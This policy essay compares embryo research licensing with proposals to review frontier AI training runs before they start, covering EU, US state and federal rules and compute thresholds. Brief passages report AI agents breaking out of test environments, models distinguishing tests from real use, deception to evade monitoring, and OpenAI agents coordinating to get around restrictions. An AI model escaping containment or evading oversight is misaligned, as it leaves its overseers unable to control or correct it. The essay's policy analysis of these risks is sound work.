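# Reviewing frontier AI training runs before they start, on the model of embryo research oversight

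## Embryo research and AI training: what is being compared

Prior review means that someone other than the researcher decides whether a piece of work may start. Several countries have required it for research on human embryos since the early 1990s. Some AI researchers, campaigners and legislators now want something similar for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A developer would need permission before beginning a training run, the computation that produces a model from data. Although the two fields share almost no science, reviewers in both face the difficulty of ruling on something that does not exist yet.

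### Embryos, stem cells and cloning

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a treatment for infertility. Doctors collect eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilise them in a dish and transfer an embryo to the womb a few days later. Hormone injections make several eggs mature at once, so couples often have more embryos than they need at first, and clinics freeze the rest. Some couples use the frozen embryos later. Others ask the clinic to discard them, give them to another couple or donate them to research.

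About five days after fertilisation, an embryo is a hollow ball of one or two hundred cells, called a blastocyst, with a small cluster inside that would later form the body. If a researcher removes that cluster and grows it under the right conditions, its cells keep dividing without specialising and can still become any tissue of the body. These are embryonic stem cells, and the descendants of one such cluster make up a stem cell line. Doctors hope to grow tissue from them to repair, for example, damaged spinal cords or failing retinas. The moral objection is that removing the cluster ordinarily destroys the embryo.

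Nuclear transfer is a way of making an embryo without fertilisation. A researcher replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell and prompts the egg to start dividing. The resulting embryo carries nearly the same genes as the person or animal that supplied the body cell. In research cloning, scientists grow the embryo for a few days and take stem cells from it, which would match the donor's tissue. In reproductive cloning, they transfer the embryo to a womb so that it develops into a child. The laboratory work is identical until the transfer to the womb, which makes that step a convenient place for a legal limit. A legislature can permit cloning for research and still make it a crime to put the embryo into a woman.

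### Rules that came before the treatments

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Birth in England of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby |
| 1982–84 | A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock studies IVF and embryo research, and publishes its report |
| 1990 | The UK Parliament makes it a crime to create or use embryos outside the body without a licence |
| January 1996 | The US Congress bars federal health money from research that destroys embryos |
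| July 1996 | Birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell; her makers announce it in February 1997 |
| 1998 | James Thomson's group in Wisconsin reports the first human embryonic stem cell lines |
| 2001 | The UK bans reproductive cloning |
| 2005 | The US National Academies recommend special review committees for embryonic stem cell research |
| 2010 | A US company treats the first patient in a trial of cells grown from human embryonic stem cells |

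Every rule in the table was made before the first patient was treated, and the British licensing law and the American funding ban were passed before anyone had derived human embryonic stem cells. Scientists first derived stem cells from a cloned human embryo in 2013, twelve years after Britain outlawed using such embryos to make a child.

IVF itself is the exception. Children had already been born through IVF when the Warnock committee first met, so the committee was partly regulating a treatment in use and partly setting terms for future research. AI in 2026 is in a similar position. Frontier models are used daily on a huge scale, but the systems that most worry advocates of prior review have not been built yet.

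### What a training run is

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, are learned during training rather than written by hand. A computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it involves.

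AI training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge and no particular purpose.

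Developers then train the base model further, a stage called post-training. They may train it on worked examples from one field, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct, as in mathematics and programming. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer a question. A permission that covered only pretraining would therefore miss a growing share of what makes a model capable.

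### Why the results are only partly predictable

Developers can forecast one thing well. The loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts its data, and in pretraining it falls smoothly as computation grows. Researchers describe the relation with a scaling law, typically of the form

L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

where C is the computation used, L₀ is a floor that no amount of computation gets below, and a and b are constants estimated from small runs. If b is 0.05, for example, a thousand times more computation removes about 30 per cent of the loss that lies above the floor. A developer can fit the curve on cheap models and read off the loss of an expensive one before paying for it.

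A reviewer, though, wants to know what the model will be able to do, and forecasts of this have a mixed record. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average score on a set of programming problems from runs that used a thousand times less computation, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) recounts, but performance on individual problems did not always follow the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. Some abilities even get worse as models grow before they get better.

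The hardest abilities to predict are those that seem to appear suddenly. Small models all score about the same on such tasks, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains. Part of this apparent suddenness comes from how people score the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right half the time solves the whole task about once in a thousand attempts, while one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time solves it about once in three. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump on the whole task. Finer measurements reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

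Models that reach the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when nobody could have named those abilities beforehand. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls this pattern perplexity-capability correspondence. It would help a reviewer assess a run that repeats what others have already done, but it helps much less at the frontier, where the purpose of a run is to reach a loss that no earlier model has reached. Post-training adds further uncertainty because it can change performance substantially even when pretraining computation stays the same, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out.

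### Review before training and review before release

Reviewers can test a model before its release, but before training starts they can only assess the developer's plan and past record. The plan covers the intended amount of computation, the data, the security arrangements, and the checks the developer promises to make along the way. The later review seems much better informed, which raises the question of why anyone would want the earlier one.

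A model can do harm without being released. Companies use new models internally first, and Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls the governance of that practice a "critical blind spot". Thieves can also copy an unreleased model's weights. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AI agents had recently broken out of test environments and entered government systems. They listed weak controls on training, containment and internal use as one gap in British policy, and the lack of safety evidence before release as another. Some developers make the same distinction in their own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats the conditions for halting development separately from those for halting deployment.

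A regulator will also feel more pressure to approve a finished training run than a planned one, because refusal would mean writing off the money already spent on it. Tests on a finished model also provide limited information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier.

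Embryo law applies control early. In Britain, a scientist needs permission to create an embryo, long before any question of placing it in a womb. The Warnock committee asked how it is right to treat a human embryo, so its rules protect the embryo, which poses no threat to anyone outside the laboratory. Review of AI training would instead exist to protect everyone else, so being unable to foresee the result of a training run is a more serious handicap for reviewers than unpredictability was for embryologists.

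### Who has drawn the comparison

People have drawn two lessons from this history. One is that society can stop a technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. A footnote listed human cloning among the technologies that society had already paused. The letter also quoted OpenAI's remark that it might at some point be important to get "independent review before starting to train future systems", and said that point had come. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of superintelligence, also counts human cloning among the red lines that exist in practice.

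Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, draws the other lesson, about how a country reaches a decision, in her book *AI Needs You* (2024). Harding explains in *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help* that the book uses the space race, IVF and the internet as examples of technologies that scientists, politicians and the public managed together. According to the Morning Star's review, in her chapter on Warnock she discusses the embryo rules alongside large language models and credits the committee with taking IVF out of British party politics at a time of fierce cultural conflict.

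The argument reached Parliament on 8 January 2026, in a House of Lords debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, only one of the thirteen members who spoke invoked Warnock. She was Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer and not the Harding who wrote *AI Needs You*. She argued that the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, studies what models do but not what they ought to do. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to settle that question, as Warnock's committee had for embryo research. The minister, Lord Leong, did not respond to the comparison. When Baroness Harding asked again on 26 January, the government praised the institute's existing work (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

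Three days later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath repeated her case and called for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable but backed a commission. Lord Clement-Jones said that a Lords committee had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier and that nobody had followed it. Hansard (2026) records all three statements under 29 January.

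These speeches get some of the history wrong. Lord Hunt said the committee worked on IVF long before science had made it possible, but Louise Brown, the first baby born through IVF, was four years old when the committee began. Both he and Baroness Harding said that embryos then survived only about two days in the laboratory, although Robert Edwards's group had grown them to the blastocyst stage by 1971. Their larger point still holds, because no one reported keeping an embryo alive for close to the committee's proposed limit of 14 days until 2016.

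Prior review differs from both a commission and a ban. Warnock's committee proposed that another body approve experiments, and never approved one itself. People who cite the committee have given much less attention to the day-to-day work of approving or refusing particular projects.

### Three instruments and four questions

Embryo research offers three examples of controls that apply before work begins. A funding rider is a clause in a spending law that forbids spending public money on a stated purpose, such as the American ban on funding research that destroys embryos. A research licence is a time-limited legal permission for one project, and doing the work without one is a crime. In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) grants these licences. An embryonic stem cell research oversight (ESCRO) committee is a panel that a US research institution sets up to review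 its own scientists' proposals.

Whether any of these would work on AI training depends on four questions. The first is who pays for the work. A condition on public money binds only those who need it. University biologists often do, but AI companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in their own infrastructure.

An inspector can look at an embryo under a microscope and check the freezer against the clinic's records, but a model's weights are a vast list of numbers that even its developers understand poorly. The building full of chips is far easier to see than the model, though opinions differ on how long that will last. Lord Markham told the Lords on 29 January that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. His claim is hard to reconcile with training runs that occupy a hundred thousand chips, but it becomes more plausible as developers learn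 to spread training over several sites or to train small models cheaply on the output of large ones.

It also matters whether an outsider can establish that the forbidden act happened. An outsider can establish whether a cloned embryo has entered a womb. Computation can also be measured, so a law can set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. But the amount of computation is only a proxy for the dangerous abilities that legislators have in mind, and *From Slaves to Synths?* doubts that law can easily define likeness to a human mind in computational terms.

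The final comparison is whether the work can move elsewhere. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay in favour of prohibiting superintelligence, concedes that developers can generally escape a local ban on developing a technology by moving. Baroness Harding acknowledged this risk in the speech where she praised Warnock. Britain already faces the problem, because firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, beyond the reach of any British licence.

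## What AI developers must report or submit before training today

As of December 2026, a developer in the European Union or the United States can start a training run of any size without permission. It may have to tell a regulator about the run, publish a general safety policy, and produce evidence about the finished model when it goes on sale. These requirements come from one European law and a few American state laws. Members of Congress have drafted at least seven bills that would add to these duties. One would halt advanced AI development until a new agency had written rules for reviewing it.

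### The European notice

The EU's AI Act is the only law now in force that can require developers to report a particular training run before it begins. The Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole European market, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. Developers usually know this early because they reserve their chips long in advance. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission says it expects them to estimate the total training compute before a large pretraining run starts.

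Even a developer that waited until its run passed 10^25 FLOP would have to give notice soon afterwards. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days at a steady pace passes 10^25 FLOP on the second day. Notice would be due around day 16, with more than four-fifths of the run left.

The notice has few consequences, though. The Commission adds the model to a public list. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and training continues while the Commission decides whether to accept or reject the argument. The developer also takes on continuing duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

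A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, turns these duties into steps for companies that sign it. A signatory writes a safety framework, runs light tests at chosen points during development, and reports on the model to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. It also commits to continuing development only while it judges the risk acceptable. This comes close to a hold point, where work must stop until a reviewer allows it to continue, but the company is its own reviewer. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

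Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but it has no power to stop a training run from starting. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that trained a huge model only for its own use could therefore argue that it owed no notice.

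### The state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from a Washington think tank, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Despite agreement on these broad duties, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU's approach, found continuing disagreement over definitions and scope, details that have often held up legislation.

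SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The law therefore covers a developer from the first day of such a run, but it does not require the developer to do anything in particular on that day. The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use those assessments to decide whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The framework does not have to explain how they decide whether to train one. Every three months, these companies also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. All developers covered by the law must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

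Incident reporting is the requirement most likely to matter during training. In California, stolen weights or a loss of control count as a critical incident only if someone is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which could happen partway through training, counts even if nobody is hurt, provided the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a federal draft circulated in June 2026 did not require actual harm, but also left out deception.

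In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a developer to have a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to fully shut down the model before starting to train it. The bill would not have required official approval of the training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not include a comparable list of pre-training requirements.

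### Reporting to Washington

For a short time the federal government also asked about runs in advance. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training above 10^26 FLOP that they were carrying out or planning, how they protected the model's weights, and what their safety tests had found. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that covered plans for the next six months. It never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

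Biden's order gave officials no power to refuse a training run, but it would have given them advance notice of one, which any reviewer needs first. No American law now in force replaces the order.

Trump's June 2026 order concerns finished models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), developers may voluntarily give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but the order gives the agencies no authority to approve or block a launch.

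In September 2026 six companies went further and signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. The companies have since agreed dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls and, if possible, have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. They have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish, and they may continue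 training in the meantime.

### Whether duties attach mainly to release

Supporters of earlier review often complain that nearly all binding duties apply when a model is released. The table sorts the existing rules by the stage at which they apply.

| Rule | Before training | During training | By release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice, if the developer knows the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Notice, if not already given; risk assessment and security | Technical documents; under the Code, a report on the model | Serious incidents |
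| California SB 53 | A general safety framework, but nothing about the particular run | Critical incidents | Public report on the model | Critical incidents; risks from internal use every three months |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A general safety framework, but nothing about the particular run | Critical incidents | Public report on the model | Critical incidents |
| US order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Nothing | Nothing | Early access for security agencies | Nothing |

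Developers must provide evidence of what a particular model can do, and what they have done about its dangers, when the model is about to reach customers. Similarly, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to register certain services before offering them to the public, but exempt development work that serves no public users.

Some rules on what developers must report and how they must act apply before a model goes on sale, or even if it never does. The European notice can come before the first day of training, and California's incident and internal-use reports do not depend on whether a model is ever sold. Internal use is a kind of release, to the company's own staff and systems, and lawmakers have begun to treat it that way. No rule in the table requires an outsider to decide whether a training run may start. British law requires such a decision for every embryo research project.

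### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July after drafting it with the Democrat Lori Trahan (H.R. 9925, as noted in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo, 2026). Under the bill, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with the Commerce Department and paid a fee. This requirement amounts to a business registration rather than a licence, because the statement contains only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. It need not mention any planned run, and the department cannot reject it on the grounds that a run looks dangerous.

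Most of the July bill's other duties resemble California's. The biggest addition is a system of private assessors, called independent verification organisations, that the department would license. The largest developers would have to hire one, open their records and systems to it, and receive an assessment at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, including for models used only in-house. It could recommend changes but not stop a run. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

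The Secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on fresh findings. This power could stop a training run, but only in an emergency, because the government would have to show that catastrophe was imminent. An applicant for an embryo research licence, by contrast, has to satisfy the authority before starting the research.

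It is also unclear whether the brake would apply to a run that had not begun, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A court could read the power as starting only when a run passes that threshold. The clearest exception is that an order against one model would also cover later models trained substantially on its outputs or weights, unless the order provided otherwise.

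Two clauses in the bill would have made prior review harder to introduce later. The first would have allowed federal officials, including the President, to restrict a developer's work on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. The second would have stopped states from imposing new duties in this field, including requiring developers to get approval before training. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The new version lacks binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

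### Bills that would test or block finished models

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy an advanced system unless they took part. In the bill, "deploy" means giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not cover training or internal use.

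The duty to cooperate starts earlier, however, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer. A developer would have to hand over code, training data, weights and details of the training on request, and refusing would be an offence even if the company never released the model. The department could inspect a half-trained model but could not order the company to stop training it. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which might include licensing.

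Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill by mid-September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender 2026). Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the draft would give developers a duty of care to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, and their talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold 2026).

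Two further proposals appeared in early December. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, officials have more influence over releases than the June order formally gives them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or the inputs used to develop them, such as computation. A limit on computation would restrict training directly, from the start of a run. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

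Other members want to monitor or interrupt development without requiring advance approval. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the means to do so. A bill described by Rep. Whitesides's office would direct the standards centre to track how much of the research behind new AI systems is being done by existing ones.

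### Pausing until there are rules

By contrast, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, H.R. 10538, would normally require permission for advanced AI work. It would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across many fields. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules and review processes, as Sanders and Casar explain in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes this as in effect a permit system. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide which systems counted as advanced, and companies would have to give it complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres.

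The sponsors argue that voluntary promises have failed. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and charges that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. It also cites an episode in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The episode is another sign that review before release may come too late, but it is weaker evidence for review before training, because closer monitoring might have caught the agents sooner.

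The pause has no end date, and the time needed to build an agency is hard to predict. The July FRONTIER Act allows 180 days just for writing its main rules, and the SAFE AI Act allows 18 months for most of its measures. The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began two years after the AI Act entered into force. Britain had a longer gap, of about six years, but did not halt embryo research. A voluntary authority founded by the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists reviewed projects from 1985 until the HFEA took over in 1991. No comparable body reviews AI training runs, although the auditors that six companies have promised to hire could become one.

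Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections, which improved the prospects for AI legislation in general. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the party to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda. Wilkins doubts that more moderate Democrats will support the Sanders-Casar bill. Any current bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses and must start again. A new version would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

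### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has postponed a training run without being told to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend) than was then in place. No incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

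The decision partly answers the charge Sanders's office made three months earlier. It also shows that a developer can identify reasons to wait before a model exists and act on them while waiting is still fairly easy. Both of Anthropic's reasons concern the state of its own preparations, which an outside reviewer could also examine without predicting what the model would be able to do.

But the delay is not prior review, because Anthropic set the standard and will decide when it has met it. No law would have stopped it from starting in November, and the delay binds no other company. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay but thinks it does not go far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, objects in particular that Amodei says little about international coordination.

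Amodei, who heads a leading AI developer, wants legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies with access similar to that of employees, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last two would govern development itself, which goes beyond what any law now requires.

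### The case against controlling development

Opponents argue that government should regulate how people use AI. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings. He warned that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. On this view, a review triggered by the size of a training run would burden harmless projects and falsely reassure the public about dangerous ones. The objection is strong where the danger depends on the use, as with a model that screens job applicants. It is weaker for a model that can escape its developer's control, because such a model could cause harm without any customer using it.

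Delay has drawbacks too. Amodei accepts that the risks are serious but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage that Lifland quotes. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a new agency took 18 months to write its rules, a pause that bound only American companies could use up the whole lead. Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same race. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead could cover. He would therefore pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then seek an international agreement. If the talks failed, he would resume as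 slowly as the competition allowed.

A more limited objection is that review should be compulsory but happen later. If evaluators tested every model before a company used it internally, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, they would have an actual model to examine, and the testing would still come before most of the harm. Much of the case for review before training would then rest on what can go wrong between the start of a run and the first internal use. Thieves could steal the weights, or the model could misbehave while practising tasks with access to real computer systems. Reviewers would also still face pressure to approve a run that is already paid for.

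## Deciding which training runs need permission

A system of prior review needs a rule for which work researchers must submit. Most work will be exempt, because AI companies run many small experiments for every frontier model they train, and no agency could study a plan for each one. The rule also has to account for new methods, because a developer who finds one it does not cover needs no permission. This problem arose in British embryo law eleven years after Parliament passed it.

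### The 1990 definition of an embryo

The UK's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", meaning once there are two cells. It also counted an egg still being fertilised as an embryo, so anyone who fertilised a human egg in a dish needed a licence from the moment fertilisation began.

The drafters had thought about cloning, and section 3(3)(d) barred the HFEA from licensing anyone to replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell with a nucleus from another cell. But the technique scientists later developed puts the new nucleus into an egg, as the Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains. An egg is not an embryo, so the ban did not cover the technique. The definition of an embryo did not seem to apply either, because no sperm is involved and fertilisation never happens.

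Officials knew about the difficulty but thought the Act covered cloning. According to The Independent's *Cloning of babies can go ahead, court rules*, the HFEA and the Human Genetics Advisory Commission reported in 1998, after legal advice, that ministers and the HFEA were "content" on this point. Britain's ban on reproductive cloning rested on that advice. No statute specifically prohibited cloning a baby, and the HFEA intended to refuse any application to do it.

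### The cloning case

In 2001 the Pro-Life Alliance, a group opposed to embryo research, asked the High Court to rule that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos. A win would leave those embryos with no legal protection, but Gillott (2001), in *Phoney debate about cloning*, noted that it might eventually force Parliament to reopen the main sections of the Act. On 15 November Mr Justice Crane ruled for the Alliance. Reproductive cloning no longer needed a licence, so the HFEA could not block it by refusing one, as the Department of Health (2001) explained in its notes to the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*.

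The government introduced a bill in the House of Lords on 21 November. The Lords passed it on the 26th and the Commons on the 29th, and it became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. The UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001) made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation".

The new Act did not cover laboratory work, so on the High Court's reading a scientist could still clone human embryos for research without a licence. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that judgment on 18 January 2002, as a health minister told Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 30 January 2002 vol 379 c418W*, 2002).

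The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed with the Court of Appeal in March 2003. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, the judges held that "where fertilisation is complete" described when protection began, rather than which embryos received it. Parliament had set out to protect live human embryos outside the body, and how they were made did not matter to that purpose. Lord Bingham cited an earlier case in which a judge had accepted a tape recording as a "document". But the judges did not extend the ban in section 3(3)(d) in the same way. Cloning an embryo for research therefore required a licence, which the HFEA was free to grant.

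A critic in the Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* complained that the ruling would bring any future way of making an embryo under the Act, such as merging two eggs or two sperm. It roughly did, but that meant these methods needed a licence, when otherwise there would have been no control over them at all.

An AI law could not count on judges to rescue it in the same way. The British judges had a clear purpose to work from and wording that could be read in more than one way. No court could read a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as 10^25, even if a smaller run turned out to be dangerous. American judges also tend to give a statute's wording more weight than its purpose.

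### Wording that covers new methods

The American funding rider avoids the British problem because it defines an embryo by its starting material, so it also covers embryos made with new techniques. In the text that NIH's *Human Embryo Research and Cloning Ban* gives grant holders, a human embryo includes any organism derived from human eggs, sperm or body cells "by fertilization, parthenogenesis, cloning, or any other means". (Parthenogenesis is the development of an egg without sperm.) Lawyers can still argue over what counts as an organism, a question that embryo models make harder. Such broad wording does less damage in a funding rule than in a criminal law, because a scientist whose work is ruled out can still look for private money.

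Britain eventually chose similar wording. The UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008) extended the definition to an egg undergoing any other process capable of resulting in an embryo. The Act also replaced the emergency law of 2001.

European AI law has a catch-all similar to "any other means". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it is hard to work out what that includes.

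### Counting the computation

For most large language models, a simple formula gives the approximate computation used in pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, here meaning the model's weights. D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words the developer trains the model on. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Running the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. If a model uses only a fraction of its weights on any one token, P is the number of active parameters.

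Suppose a developer plans a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is twelve times the European threshold and slightly above the Californian one. The developer knows both figures before training starts, and a reviewer could know them then too.

The Commission describes a second method, based on the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their top speed, and the share of that speed they actually reach. One of its worked examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes it reaches half of that. At that rate, 100,000 chips would finish the run above in about 28 days. A reviewer could check one method against the other. A developer that described this run but had reserved the same chips for three months would need to explain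 the extra time.

Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. In the example, the true figure could lie anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26, on either side of California's threshold. The developer could also cut the data to 16 trillion tokens, which would lower the estimate to 9.6 × 10^25 and exempt the run from the law. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), warns that companies may game thresholds in this way. Regulators would then have to spend their time auditing training practices, without a matching gain in safety.

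### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers pretraining. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the standard view when lawmakers first proposed thresholds was that pretraining used about 99 per cent of training computation. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that post-training used 10 to 20 per cent and expected that share to grow.

Much of the growth comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model uses computation to try a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The Commission addresses a similar case, in which a model writes data for its own training. If the model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation for all 100. Writing a token takes roughly a third of the arithmetic of training on one, so in this case writing the samples takes more than three times as much computation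 as the training. A developer that applied the formula only to the ten samples would leave out most of the computation.

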